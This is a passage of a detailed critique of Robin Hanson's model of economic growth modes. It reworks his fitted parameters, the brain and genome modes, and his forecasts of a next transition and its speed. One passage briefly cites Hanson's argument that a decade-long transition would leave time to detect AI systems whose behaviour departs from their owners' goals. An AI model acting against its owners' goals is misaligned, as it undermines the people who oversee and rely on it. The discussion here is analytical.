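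Another objection is that Hanson assumes steady growth within each mode, which Roodman argues is the harder pattern to explain. In a standard growth model, output is used to add capital, people and technology, which then produce more output. If all the inputs grow in this way, then under most plausible assumptions growth either speeds up or dies away. It settles at a constant rate only if the modeller sets some input, such as technology, to grow at a constant rate regardless of output. Roodman admits that recent history fits his argument poorly, since American income per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, at about 1.7% a year.

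Roodman's alternative, written in 2020 and posted on arXiv in 2026, is a hyperbolic model with random shocks. In his model, growth has one part that rises with world product, another that stays constant and usually represents depreciation, and a random part whose effects carry forward, so that an early plague or invention changes the later path of growth. The first part depends on world product raised to a power B, called the scale effect. He estimates B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of world product raises that part of growth by about 46% (author's calculation). The median year in which simulated paths reach infinity is 2047. Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources, and that the world economy may be less stable than recent growth suggests.

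This model specifies a distribution for its errors, so the actual errors can be checked against it. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, refitted the model to the data before each date and simulated the outcome at that date. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, without runs of high or low values. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century probably broke with the past, as Hanson's modes imply. But the test provides little evidence about whether growth was steady before or after that break, which a sequence of exponential modes also requires.

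### Which parts of the fit are secure

Hanson's two versions describe nearly the same past. The table shows the doubling time of world product that each implies at different dates (author's calculations from the fitted parameters).

| Year | Sum of four exponentials | CES combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 430 years | 540 years |
| 1700 | 130 years | 150 years |
| 1800 | 75 years | 62 years |
| 1900 | 26 years | 27 years |
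| 1950 | 17 years | 19 years |
| 2000 | 15 years | 14 years |
| 2100 | 15 years | 9 years |

By 2000 the sum has almost finished speeding up, while the CES version still has more than half of its speed-up ahead. The data Hanson used give little reason to prefer one to the other. The CES version's total squared error is 8.5% smaller. If the 54 errors were independent and normally distributed, the data would be about 11 times as likely under the CES version. If the long fluctuations leave only about 20 independent errors, the ratio falls to about 2.4 (author's calculation), which is weak evidence about whether industry's true doubling time is 15 years or 6.3. The crossover date is also uncertain. It moved from 2020 to about 2060 when Hanson fitted the CES version only to data up to 1900.

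The farming and industry terms stayed the same despite a large change in the prehistoric data. In the draft that Finney quoted in March 2000, Hanson's series began at one million BC, and the sum had five terms instead of four. The last three had doubling times of 860, 58 and 15 years, the same as in the May revision. In the CES version, farming's doubling time was 908 years and industry's was 6.3.

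The prehistoric part changed much more. In March, both versions had two modes before farming. In the sum version, their doubling times were 515,000 years and about 138,000 years. (The table Finney quoted gives 13,000 for the second, but only the larger figure fits the ratios printed beside it.) Two months later, after Hanson replaced the oldest population estimates, there was one mode before farming, with a doubling time of 230,000 years. So the number of modes before farming depended on which of a few early population estimates he used.

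The industry term also depends on DeLong's (1998) allowance for new kinds of goods, which accounts for about a quarter of the doublings in world product between 1800 and 2000 (author's calculation). Without it, the fitted growth rate of industry would be lower, but farming's doubling time would change little. Farming's power of 2.4, however, is poorly supported. The series Roodman built from much the same population figures has no estimate between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC, and the first half of the farming transition falls largely within that gap.

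In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson acknowledges that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor, and suggests how better data could test the model. He expects to find that the foraging era was one long mode in which humanity's productive capacity grew fairly smoothly, even if rare disasters temporarily kept people from using all of it. This is a weaker claim than steady population growth, so the population crashes described earlier don't refute it. Hanson's series can't test it either, because its figures for the foraging era are population estimates, and population would fall after a disaster even if capacity had kept growing.

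## Extending the sequence back to animal brains and early hominids

Hanson's series starts two million years ago with about 10,000 hominids, and in his curves foraging is already under way by then. He argues that an economy of human-like creatures could not begin to grow until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. He therefore takes the growth of animal brains as the mode before foraging. This gives the model a third speed-up, in addition to the two in the economic record.

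### The brain-growth mode

Hanson took his figures from a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. They begin about 550 million years ago with the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became common in the fossil record. Since then, the mass of the largest living animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and the largest relative brain size roughly every 50 million. Relative brain size is brain volume divided by body volume to the power two-thirds, which is meant to correct for the bigger brains that big animals need to run their bodies.

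Brain size is then relative brain size multiplied by body size to the power two-thirds. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and the power scales the rate for body size:

1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) ≈ 0.0295 doublings per million years

The animal-brain mode doubled once every 34 million years, or about 16 times in 550 million years. Foraging, with a doubling time of 224,000 years in Hanson's preferred fit, grew about 150 times faster. That speedup is close to the later ones, which were 250-fold for farming and 140-fold for industry. The number of doublings matches less well, since each economic mode has so far produced only eight or nine. A forecast that assumes 16 doublings for the current mode, as in the brain mode, gives a later date for the next transition.

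The calculation multiplies the largest body mass by the largest relative brain size, even though the two can come from different animals. Today the heaviest animal is the blue whale, at over 100 tonnes, while humans have the largest brains for their size. A blue whale with a human's relative brain size would have a brain of roughly 200 kilograms, but the heaviest real brain, the sperm whale's, weighs about 8 kilograms. If a single Cambrian animal came closer to having both maximums, the largest actual brain has doubled only 11 or 12 times since then, about once every 48 million years, and growth under foraging was about 210 times faster (author's calculations).

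Another difficulty is that sperm whales and elephants have larger brains than any hominid, yet they did not start an economy. Hanson's mention of hands and life on land accounts for this, but it also means that maximum brain size was not the threshold for the next mode, which began in an animal with a brain far smaller than the largest.

### Genomes and the universe

Hanson adds an even earlier mode in a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He writes that genomes seem to have doubled about every half billion years, starting about ten billion years ago. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so more than half of this mode would have happened elsewhere.

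The biologist Alexei Sharov reported similar figures in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006). He estimated the size of the functional genome in five groups of organisms, leaving out DNA that has no known function or repeats other DNA. In mammals, he counted about 15% of the genome as functional. For prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) and eukaryotes (cells with one), he used the smallest genomes found today as a guide to the earliest. The last column of the table is the author's calculation.

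| Group | Appeared | Functional genome, base pairs | Doubling time since previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 3.5 billion years ago | 500,000 | – |
| Eukaryotes | about 2 billion years ago | 2.9 million | 570 million years |
| Worms | 1 billion years ago | 73 million | 230 million years |
| Fish | 500 million years ago | 130 million | 570 million years |
| Mammals | 125 million years ago | 480 million | 200 million years |

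A straight line fits the logarithms of the five sizes closely (R² of 0.97). On this line, size grows 7.8-fold per billion years, doubling every 340 million years (author's calculation). Sharov extended the line back to a single base pair, which it reaches about ten billion years ago. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) repeated the argument with a doubling time of 376 million years and an origin 9.7 ± 2.5 billion years ago. Both papers conclude that life began before the Earth and arrived here from space.

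Sharov's reviewers, whose reports the journal printed with the paper, rejected the extrapolation. Eugene Koonin pointed out that all life was prokaryotic for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, that the graph has only one point for this period, and that there is no evidence that the largest prokaryotic genomes grew during it. He thought complexity rose quickly at first, stayed level, and rose again when eukaryotes appeared. Sharov replied that prokaryotic genomes had grown more slowly than eukaryotic ones, so treating them separately would make life even older. He was assuming that growth was never faster than in the later record, which Koonin disputed.

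Chris Adami called the paper an example of how not to analyse data. He wrote that his marathon times had fallen along a neat line over four races, but that he would not use it to predict when he would break the world record. He also suggested that growth rates probably changed with major changes in organisation, such as the move from single cells to many-celled bodies, and that separate exponentials for separate periods would be more reasonable. Using separate exponentials is close to Hanson's approach, but Adami's argument undermines Hanson's use of a single genome mode lasting billions of years.

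The fit also ignores errors in the dates. *Life After Earth* (Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever, 2013) showed that such errors flatten a fitted line, so that it reaches one base pair too far back in time. With typical errors of 500 million years, the slope needs to be about 14% steeper, and the range of plausible origins then includes 4.5 billion years ago. The corrected line still gives an earlier date. Moving that date to 4.5 billion years ago would require a slope 2.7 times steeper, which would take typical dating errors of about 1.8 billion years (author's calculation). The paper therefore shows that the data can't rule out an origin on Earth, but it doesn't provide evidence for one.

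Even if one accepts Hanson's figure, the genome mode doesn't fit his pattern. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson put the speed-ups between eras at 60 to 250 times. Going from a doubling time of half a billion years to one of 34 million years is a speed-up of only about 15 times, or 11 times using Sharov and Gordon's figure of 376 million years (author's calculations).

That article puts an era defined by the growth of the universe before the brain era, rather than a genome mode. This era runs from shortly after the Big Bang to the first animals. Hanson gives no doubling time for it, and he calls his ability to identify either of these early eras "very speculative". For most of that time the expansion was not exponential, because distances between galaxies grew roughly as the two-thirds power of the age of the universe and each doubling took longer than the last. The doubling that began one billion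 years after the Big Bang took about 1.8 billion years, and the next took about 5 billion (author's calculation). A period of slowing growth is not a growth mode under Hanson's definition.

### Comparing brains with world product

Dropping the genome and cosmic modes would change the model little. The brain mode is more important because its speed-up of 150 seems to confirm the other two speed-ups, but its size depends on which quantity is used to measure growth.

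The square of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially, but doubles in half the time. If an animal's ability to get what it needs rises with the square of its brain size, that ability doubled every 17 million years, and growth sped up about 75-fold in the transition to foraging. If ability rises with the square root of brain size, it doubled every 68 million years, and the speed-up is about 300-fold (author's calculations). Hanson can measure world product in subsistence incomes, but nobody has a comparable unit for brains.

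Absolute brain size is a defensible choice. Deaner and colleagues (2007, cited in Rospars 2013, *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence*) found that it predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates better than relative brain size. Comparisons between more distantly related groups are harder, because a monkey's brain has far more neurons than a rodent's brain of the same weight.

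The switch from brain size to population also makes it impossible to measure how sudden the transition was. Hanson's curve-fitting requires a total that both modes contribute to, and brain size and population have no such total. His table therefore has a question mark in place of the CES power for the start of foraging.

Another problem is that Russell's figures track the largest brain at each date, which belongs to a single species, whereas world product is a total. Such a record can rise without any general tendency to grow. Suppose that body size in each lineage drifts at random, as likely to halve as to double, while lineages keep splitting. The typical lineage gets no larger, but extreme sizes become more likely as the number of lineages increases, so the record rises. If the number of lineages grows exponentially, so does the record size (author's calculation). The steady doubling that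 looks like a growth mode could therefore come from drift and a rising number of species.

Genome records have the same weakness, because Sharov deliberately followed the groups whose genomes grew most and left out plants, which lagged behind. By his figures, bacterial genomes took 756 million years to double and archaeal genomes took 1,080 million, even when he used the largest genomes known today as endpoints.

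Biologists disagree about how far evolution has a direction. A chapter in the NASA volume *Life In The Universe* questions the belief, common in estimates of the number of alien civilisations, that living systems tend towards complexity and that complexity leads naturally to intelligence. Rospars reviews measurements of body size, biodiversity, and the size and components of brains, and concludes that the trends are real and general. A real trend would support Hanson's use of brain growth, but it need not be exponential.

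The growth of relative brain size appears to have sped up over time. On a scale where an annelid worm is 1, an early primate of 35 million years ago is about 40, *Australopithecus* 136 and modern humans 354. If the first such worms lived 700 million years ago, the doubling time was about 125 million years up to the early primate, 17 million from there to *Australopithecus*, and 3.4 million after that (author's calculations). This acceleration looks more like hyperbolic growth than exponential growth. Korotayev, Markov and Grinin propose a single model for biological and social evolution in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*. Growth in the social part of the model is hyperbolic because a larger population speeds up technological progress and better technology speeds up population growth.

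Hominids are the hardest case to fit to a steady brain mode. Average relative brain size in mammals took about 45 million years to double, close to Russell's 50 million years for record brain size. In hominids it doubled within about the past two million years. That is about 25 times faster than Russell's trend and about 9 times slower than the forager population grew in Hanson's model (author's calculation). The speed-up of more than a hundredfold from the brain mode to the forager mode could equally well be two smaller ones, as with the 58-year term in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

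### When foraging began

Hanson dates the start of foraging to two million BC because the genetic estimate of 10,000 people refers to roughly that time. Foraging has no crossover date like those that mark the start of farming and industry.

The traits Hanson mentions would put the start at different dates. The hominids of two million years ago had brains about half the size of ours relative to their bodies, so a human-sized brain came much later. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* refers instead to "foragers with culture", who started a few million years ago. Stone tools fit that description better, as the oldest widely accepted ones are about 2.6 million years old and some archaeologists accept others that are 3.3 million years old. Tools did not require a large brain, since *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominid from Indonesia, made them with a brain about a third the size of ours.

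If there were already 10,000 hominids when the tools of 3.3 million years ago were made, the average doubling time up to 10,000 BC becomes about 380,000 years and the speed-up from brain growth falls to about 90. Starting 2.6 million years ago instead gives a doubling time of about 300,000 years and a speed-up of about 110 (author's calculations). These changes are modest, and they matter less than whether a single process ran through the whole period. Hominids of two million years ago and those of 20,000 years ago were different species, and brain size doubled in between, so biological change and learned skills both affected how many hominids the land could support. Hanson's two early population estimates can't separate the two causes or show whether growth was steady.

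### The dispute over a revolution 50,000 years ago

Many archaeologists once thought that people abruptly began to behave in a recognisably modern way about 50,000 years ago, in a "creative explosion" best known from Europe. If that change also raised the growth rate, it would be another transition and would split the foraging era in two. As a test of his model, Hanson predicts in *Testing My Growth Model* that there was no such jump, and that growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near its full speed about 5,000 years ago.

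He quotes a report in *Science* on the evidence. "The Revolution That Wasn't", a 2000 paper by the anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, had argued that modern behaviour, including creativity, had roots in Africa going back some 300,000 years. If they were right, the apparently sudden start in Europe was a late stage of a much longer development. The report added two newer findings. A study of stone tools from South Africa concluded that hunters had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. In Jordan, excavators found a 20,000-year-old settlement full of artefacts typical of much later sites, which suggested that the farming villages of the Near East also had early roots. According to the report, many archaeologists had come to attribute apparent revolutions to gaps in the record or responses to changing conditions rather than to sudden advances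 in cognition.

Hanson says these results seem to support his model. They count against an extra transition 50,000 years ago, but they are a poor test of steady growth. By his account, even fire and writing didn't change the growth rate of their era. A burst of art and new tools could therefore have happened within a single mode, so the lack of one doesn't show that the economy grew steadily. Hyperbolic growth would also lead one to expect gradual change over 300,000 years.

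Hanson's prediction of a slow acceleration over 95,000 years also comes from outside his fitted curves. He based it on an analogy with industry, where growth accelerated from about 1600 to 1900. Those 300 years are about a third of farming's doubling time, and 95,000 years is about 40% of foraging's. In the fitted curves, growth reaches twice the foraging rate only around 7900 BC in the CES version and around 11,700 BC in the sum of exponentials (author's calculations). His preferred fit also makes the change to farming much sharper than the change to industry, whereas in the blog post he expects the two to be about equally smooth. Evidence for a slow build-up to farming would support the post's prediction and count against the fit.

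Later finds have mostly supported McBrearty and Brooks. Shell beads and engraved pieces of ochre from African sites are more than 70,000 years old, too early for a revolution that began 50,000 years ago. Few archaeologists now defend a single sudden origin of modern behaviour, though they still disagree about why such practices appeared in some places, vanished and appeared again elsewhere, and why they became much more common after 50,000 years ago. One possible reason is population, since small, scattered groups could lose skills that larger, better-connected ones would have kept. If so, the archaeological record partly reflects changes in population, but we can't tell from beads and ochre how fast the population was growing.

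## Forecasting the date, speed and suddenness of the next mode

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that the speed-up factors of all transitions come from one fixed distribution, and that the amounts by which modes enlarge the economy come from another. Each past value is then a sample of what could happen next. Dividing industry's doubling time by a past speed-up factor gives a possible doubling time for the next mode. Assuming that industry will enlarge the economy as much as an earlier mode did gives a possible starting date.

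No theory supports this assumption. Even if each mode has a threshold of scale, the thresholds need not be evenly spaced. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson concedes that no one knows the reason for any similarity in the number of doublings. He adds that it would be foolish either to expect all the patterns to continue or to ignore them.

### Speed

The economy's industrial doubling time eventually reaches 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, in the CES version and is 15 years in the sum of exponentials. The table applies each version's past speed-up factors to its own industrial doubling time. The resulting doubling times are Hanson's, and the author calculated the factors from Hanson's fitted parameters.

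| Past speed-up, if repeated | CES combination | Sum of four exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 152-fold: 2.1 weeks | 148-fold: 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 246-fold: 1.3 weeks | 267-fold: 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 144-fold: 2.3 weeks | – |
| Farming to the 58-year mode | – | 15-fold: 1 year |
| The 58-year mode to industry | – | 4-fold: 4 years |

Hanson prefers the CES version and says it suggests a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows almost seven million-fold in a year. The sum of exponentials fits the record nearly as well, but its longest doubling time is about 70 times its shortest. A doubling time of four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but imaginable (author's calculations).

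The forecast's apparent precision comes from treating the change from farming to industry as one step instead of two. The data give little reason to prefer either description, yet the choice can change the forecast by a factor of a hundred or more.

If the next speed-up equals the one from farming to industry, the new doubling time is industry's doubling time squared, divided by farming's, so the squaring also magnifies any error in industry's figure. Using 6.3 years for industry and 909 for farming gives 2.3 weeks, while using the 15 years actually seen in the data for industry gives three months. If forager numbers began to rise 100,000 years ago, farming grew only 11 times faster than foraging, and repeating that speed-up from industry's 6.3 years gives a doubling time of about seven months (author's calculations).

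Applying the rule to the past gives some idea of its accuracy. Before farming, the only earlier speed-up was the 152-fold one from animal brains to hunting, which would have suggested a doubling time of about 1,500 years for farming. The fitted figure is 909 years. Before industry, the two earlier speed-ups would have suggested a doubling time of 3.7 or 6 years for industry. That is close to the CES version's 6.3 years, but the economy has doubled only about every 15 years (author's calculations). This is a generous test, because it uses doubling times fitted to the full record and a brain mode whose growth rate depends on how one measures brains.

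### Date

Hanson measures how much a mode has grown in two ways. He compares world product at the end of the mode with what the older modes alone would have produced by then. For the CES version, he also counts how many times the mode's own curve doubles between the date it becomes the largest and the date the next mode's curve does. The table shows when the next mode would start if industry grew as much as each earlier mode did. Hanson lists the dates for each method, and this report matches them to modes by the number of doublings.

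| Earlier mode that industry matches | Sum: growth added to world product | CES: growth added to world product | CES: doublings of the mode's own curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 58-year mode | 1963 | – | – |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Animal brains | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates (1963, 1976 and 1996) had passed when Hanson wrote the May 2000 revision. The next is 2032, and four more fall between 2066 and 2075.

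The dates of 1976 and 1996 result from the slow industrial transition in the CES version. By 2000, industry had added more doublings to world product than farming or hunting had, yet its own curve becomes the largest only in 2020. Taken literally, the 1976 date means that a new mode would begin to replace industry 44 years before industry overtook farming. Counting doublings of industry's own curve from 2020 avoids this problem. Farming's curve doubled about 7.6 times while it was the largest. If industry's curve does the same, at 6.3 years per doubling, its period as the largest ends in about 2067 (author's calculation).

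The choice between the two methods therefore moves the date by 80 or 90 years. It matters even more without the brain mode, which is hard to compare with world product. The method based on the growth that industry has added to world product then gives no future date in the version Hanson prefers, so the forecast of a transition this century depends on the other method.

The dates from the sum of exponentials are hard to reproduce. The farming and hunting modes differ by 1.2 doublings of world product. That much growth takes 18 years at industry's rate, or 24 years after subtracting the growth that the older modes would have produced anyway. But the dates based on the two modes, 2032 and 2066, are 34 years apart (author's calculation). Hanson may have kept some dates from an earlier draft, in which the sum had five terms.

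To test the model's predictions, Hanson refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The sum version predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because of its later crossover date. It still gave industry a doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. A crossover in 2060 would also have moved the forecast dates of 2067 and 2075 into the early 22nd century (author's calculation).

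This test favours the sum over the CES version, even though the sum gives a vague forecast of the next doubling time. Neither result was a true prediction, because Hanson already knew how the 20th century had turned out when he chose the formulas.

Dates were even harder to predict when the economy grew slowly. Someone in the farming era who assumed that farming's curve would double as many times as hunting's had would have expected industry to take over around AD 3200, some 1,200 years too late. That error is only about 1.3 doublings, which at today's pace would take 8 to 20 years (author's calculations). So if the pattern is real, the date of the next transition should be much easier to predict in years than earlier ones were.

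### Suddenness

The speed-up factor doesn't determine how long the transition takes. To illustrate a transition, Hanson assumed a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same CES power as the industrial transition. He chose 2041 as the year the new mode first noticeably affects growth, and said that a transition starting at any other time would look much the same. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040. On his fitted curve, that factor is more than 400 million (author's calculation).

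The 2004 essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list describes a similar path year by year. The economy grows by 6% in both 2039 and 2040, give or take half a percentage point. In 2041, growth rises by no more than a normal fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The starting rate of 6% is higher than late-20th-century growth in Hanson's data because industry is still speeding up in the CES version.

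The logistic formula for the new mode's weight reproduces these figures if they are continuously compounded rates. With a 2.3-week doubling time, the extra growth from the new mode at first a little more than quadruples each year, from about 2 percentage points in 2042 to 9 in 2043 and almost 40 in 2044. The type of rate matters for the last figures, because a continuously compounded rate of 500% makes the economy about 150 times larger in a year, while a simple annual increase of 500% makes it six times larger (author's calculations).

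On this path, the new mode's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about three years. By the time it reaches 10%, the economy is already doubling every five months. Getting from the first noticeable effect to a weight of 10% takes about four years (author's calculations), so someone watching the growth statistics would have a few years of warning. For much of that time, though, growth would still be within the range of a fast-growing country today.

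A sharper transition would come with much less warning. With farming's CES power of 2.4, which has little support in the data, the weight of a 2.3-week mode would rise from 10% to 90% in about six weeks, and the whole change would take about three months from the first noticeable effect. In the sum of exponentials, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about four months if the next mode doubles every 0.05 years, seven years if it doubles every year, and about 35 years, which would hardly seem sudden to people living through it, if it doubles every four years (author's calculations).

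### How Hanson has restated the forecast

Hanson has repeated the forecast many times since 1998, with different numbers.

| Version | When the next mode starts | New doubling time | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years | – |
| May 2000 | within a century | perhaps as short as two weeks | about six years in the illustration |
| December 2000 | within a century | days | – |
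| 2004 | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days | about five years |
| 2008 | overdue, or by about 2075 | a week to a month | about five years to reach million-fold growth |
| 2016 | in roughly the next century | a month or less | five years |
| 2023 | in the next few centuries | a few months or less | about a decade |

Hanson's confidence has varied too. In May 2000, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would come within a century if one took the model seriously and future transitions resembled past ones. By December, the revised paper's abstract said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. Using a different model in a June 1998 paper about the supply of investment capital, he had projected that the economy would enter a fast-growth mode later, in roughly another century and a half, or around 2150.

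The 2004 essay's range of 7 to 16 days for the next doubling time comes from speed-ups of 150 to 300 times. The 300-fold figure comes from comparing the growth of animal brains with the expansion of the universe, which Hanson expects to double the distance between galaxies every ten billion years. Without that comparison, the largest speed-up is about 250-fold and the shortest doubling time is about nine days (author's calculation). The estimate of about 70 years until the next mode also depends on animal brains. Brain size doubled 16 times and industry had doubled a little over nine times, so matching that number would take about seven more doublings at roughly ten years each.

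The figures in the 2008 article are inconsistent. It says the economy doubles about every 15 years, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and the new doubling time would be between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks. The published range fits a starting doubling time of about six years, which gives five weeks and nine days (author's calculations). Hanson seems to have combined the lower speed-up factor, based on industry's observed 15-year doubling time, with the faster doubling time that the CES version predicts for the future.

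The article's date of 2075 has the same problem. The economy had doubled ten times in the industrial mode by 2008, so it needed six more doublings to match the 16 of the animal-brain mode. At 15 years each, those would take until 2098 (author's calculation). The economy could reach 16 doublings by 2075 only if growth sped up along the CES curve before a new mode began.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought one of the shortest estimates to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). Drawing on Hanson's paper, he wrote that another transition of similar size would leave the world economy doubling about every two weeks. He left out the much slower growth that the sum of exponentials also allowed.

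Hanson's more recent versions are slower. In 2016, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* predicted that within a five-year period, the economy would be doubling every month or faster, and *Testing My Growth Model* gives the same figures. Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, said the change would take roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Speeding up a 15-year doubling time 60-fold gives three months, so this version fits the growth seen so far rather than the faster growth that the CES version predicts.

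The longer transition fits the longer doubling time. With industry's CES power, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 68 of the new mode's doubling times. That is nearly six years for a mode that doubles every month and about 11 for one that doubles every two months (author's calculations). Hanson's estimate of suddenness therefore depends on his estimate of speed, and if the doubling time is wrong, the length of the transition will be wrong by about the same proportion.

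He also expects the next mode to be short. In the 2016 post he says it would last a year or so before something else changed, and in the 2023 post he says another transition could come within a year or two. This follows from the assumption about doublings, since 9 to 16 doublings of a month each would take 9 to 16 months. In the May 2000 paper, the next mode ends after 40 years even with a doubling time of two years and 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any mode has had so far.

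But a mode can't both arrive as gradually as industry and end after nine doublings at its full speed. If a new mode's curve had doubled nine times since becoming the largest, growth would have reached only about 64% of the mode's final rate. Industry would be at about 62% of its final rate in 2067, the earliest date obtained by counting doublings of its own curve (author's calculations). On these assumptions, growth would never settle at a steady rate between transitions, which is a problem for a model that treats steady growth as normal and transitions as rare.

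### Objections to the method and comparison with current forecasts

A reader commenting on *Testing My Growth Model* objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because most people who heard it would be dead before anyone could check it. The objection is stronger against the 2023 version of the forecast, whose period is the "next few centuries". That period extends beyond all ten of the original sample dates, so the 2023 forecast could still come true even if all of them passed without a transition.

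*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the 2023 post, asks what rule of inference connects the past transitions to the next one, and argues that one can tell whether a historical trend applies to a new event only after working out how the event would unfold. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York. If the explosion wrecked the world economy, it would do so in minutes, much faster than any past economic transition, but this speed is no evidence about whether the bomb could cause human extinction. Answering that question requires working out what the explosion would do.

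Hanson used the ten-year transition to argue that ordinary testing of computer systems would leave plenty of time to notice AI systems whose behaviour departed from their owners' goals. In a comment under the reply, Hanson (apparently) objects that his critic appeals only to uncertainty and offers no other basis for estimating rates. That is a fair answer to a rival forecast with no numbers behind it, but it doesn't show that ten years is a good estimate. His own formulas allow anything from a few months to several decades.

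Many current forecasts of fast growth predict much slower growth than Hanson's. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several from people who work on AI or write about it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions growth of 30% and beyond for the coming decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to allow for economic doublings in the 2030s. On Hanson's illustrative path, the economy passes through all of these rates between 2042 and 2045, on its way to doubling every few weeks.

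Growth of 10 to 15% a year wouldn't require a new mode in the CES version. That version predicts that industry will eventually reach a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11.6% a year. But it predicts that this will take more than a century, so double-digit growth in the 2030s would come much earlier than predicted (author's calculation).

The economists Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. If they are right, a transition in 2032 is very unlikely, but the other six dates that have not yet passed, from 2066 to 2162, are beyond the period they discuss.

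## Whether so few past transitions can support a forecast

Hanson's three economic modes give him only two transitions to forecast from, hunting to farming and farming to industry. To get a third, he has to count the growth of animal brains as a mode, and brain size is hard to compare with world product.

He infers from these cases that growth will speed up again, roughly when, and by how much. The evidence is better for some of these inferences than for others, and the brain mode affects each differently.

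### How large the speed-up would be

Hanson expresses each speed-up as the number of times the doubling time halved. In the CES version, the doubling time halved 7.3 times between animal brains and hunting, 7.9 times between hunting and farming, and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Halving the doubling time 7.9 times makes growth about 240 times faster.

Suppose that these figures are independent draws from a single normal distribution (a bell curve). A standard formula then gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next draw 95% of the time:

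mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of cases, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples, because they give a poorer estimate of the true spread. It is about 2 for a large sample, 4.3 for three cases and 12.7 for two.

The two economic speed-ups have a mean of 7.55 halvings and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the interval runs from −0.15 to 15.25 halvings. The next mode could therefore be anywhere from no faster than industry to about 39,000 times faster. Using Hanson's unrounded doubling times raises the upper limit to 68,000 times. The table shows how other choices change the interval (author's calculations).

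| Speed-ups used | Industry's doubling time | 95% interval for the next speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry (CES) | 6.3 years | none to 39,000-fold | 6.3 years to 1.4 hours |
| The same, plus brain size | 6.3 years | 48- to 650-fold | 48 days to 3.5 days |
| The same, plus the square of brain size | 6.3 years | 9- to 2,200-fold | 8.5 months to 1 day |
| The same, plus brain size | 15 years, as observed | 4- to 4,500-fold | 4 years to 1.2 days |
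| All four in the sum of exponentials | 15 years | none to 48,000-fold | 15 years to 2.8 hours |

Nearly all of the forecast's precision therefore comes from the brain mode. Its speed-up is close to the other two, but the interval narrows mostly because there are three cases instead of two, which cuts the multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3. Without the brain mode, a range of about 50- to 680-fold has only an 80% chance of containing the next speed-up. The interval widens again if an animal's abilities rise with the square of its brain size, or if industry's true doubling time is the 15 years seen in the data.

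If all the speed-ups are drawn in random order from the same distribution, whether or not it is a bell curve, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With three past cases, it has a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and the largest, and with two it has a 33% chance. Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore has at most a 50% chance of being right, even if the pattern is real and every doubling time is exact.

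The two economic speed-ups aren't independent either, because both depend on farming's doubling time. If farming grew more slowly than Hanson estimates, the first speed-up was smaller and the second larger. With a farming doubling time of 1,570 years, the average in DeLong's preferred series from 10,000 BC to 1500, the first speed-up becomes 143-fold and the second 249-fold, almost exactly the reverse of Hanson's figures (author's calculation).

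Hanson could reply that three figures this close together are unlikely to be a coincidence. If each speed-up were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15 halvings of the doubling time, all three would fall within 0.7 halvings of each other only about 0.6% of the time, and the two economic ones about 9% of the time (author's calculation). But only the CES version gives similar speed-ups. In the sum of exponentials, the doubling time halves 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 times.

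### When it would come

The same method gives an even vaguer date. World product doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode and 7.6 times during the farming mode, which puts the upper limit for industry at about 23 doublings and the lower limit below zero. Industry had already produced 9.2 doublings by 2000. At the observed pace of one doubling every 15 years, it would reach the upper limit around 2200 (author's calculation).

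The brain mode makes the forecast of the next transition's date less precise, because its 16 doublings raise the upper limit to 33, which the industry mode would reach around 2360 (author's calculation). Hanson's claim that the transition will probably come within a century therefore depends on treating a few sample dates as if they covered most of the possibilities.

### Whether it will come at all

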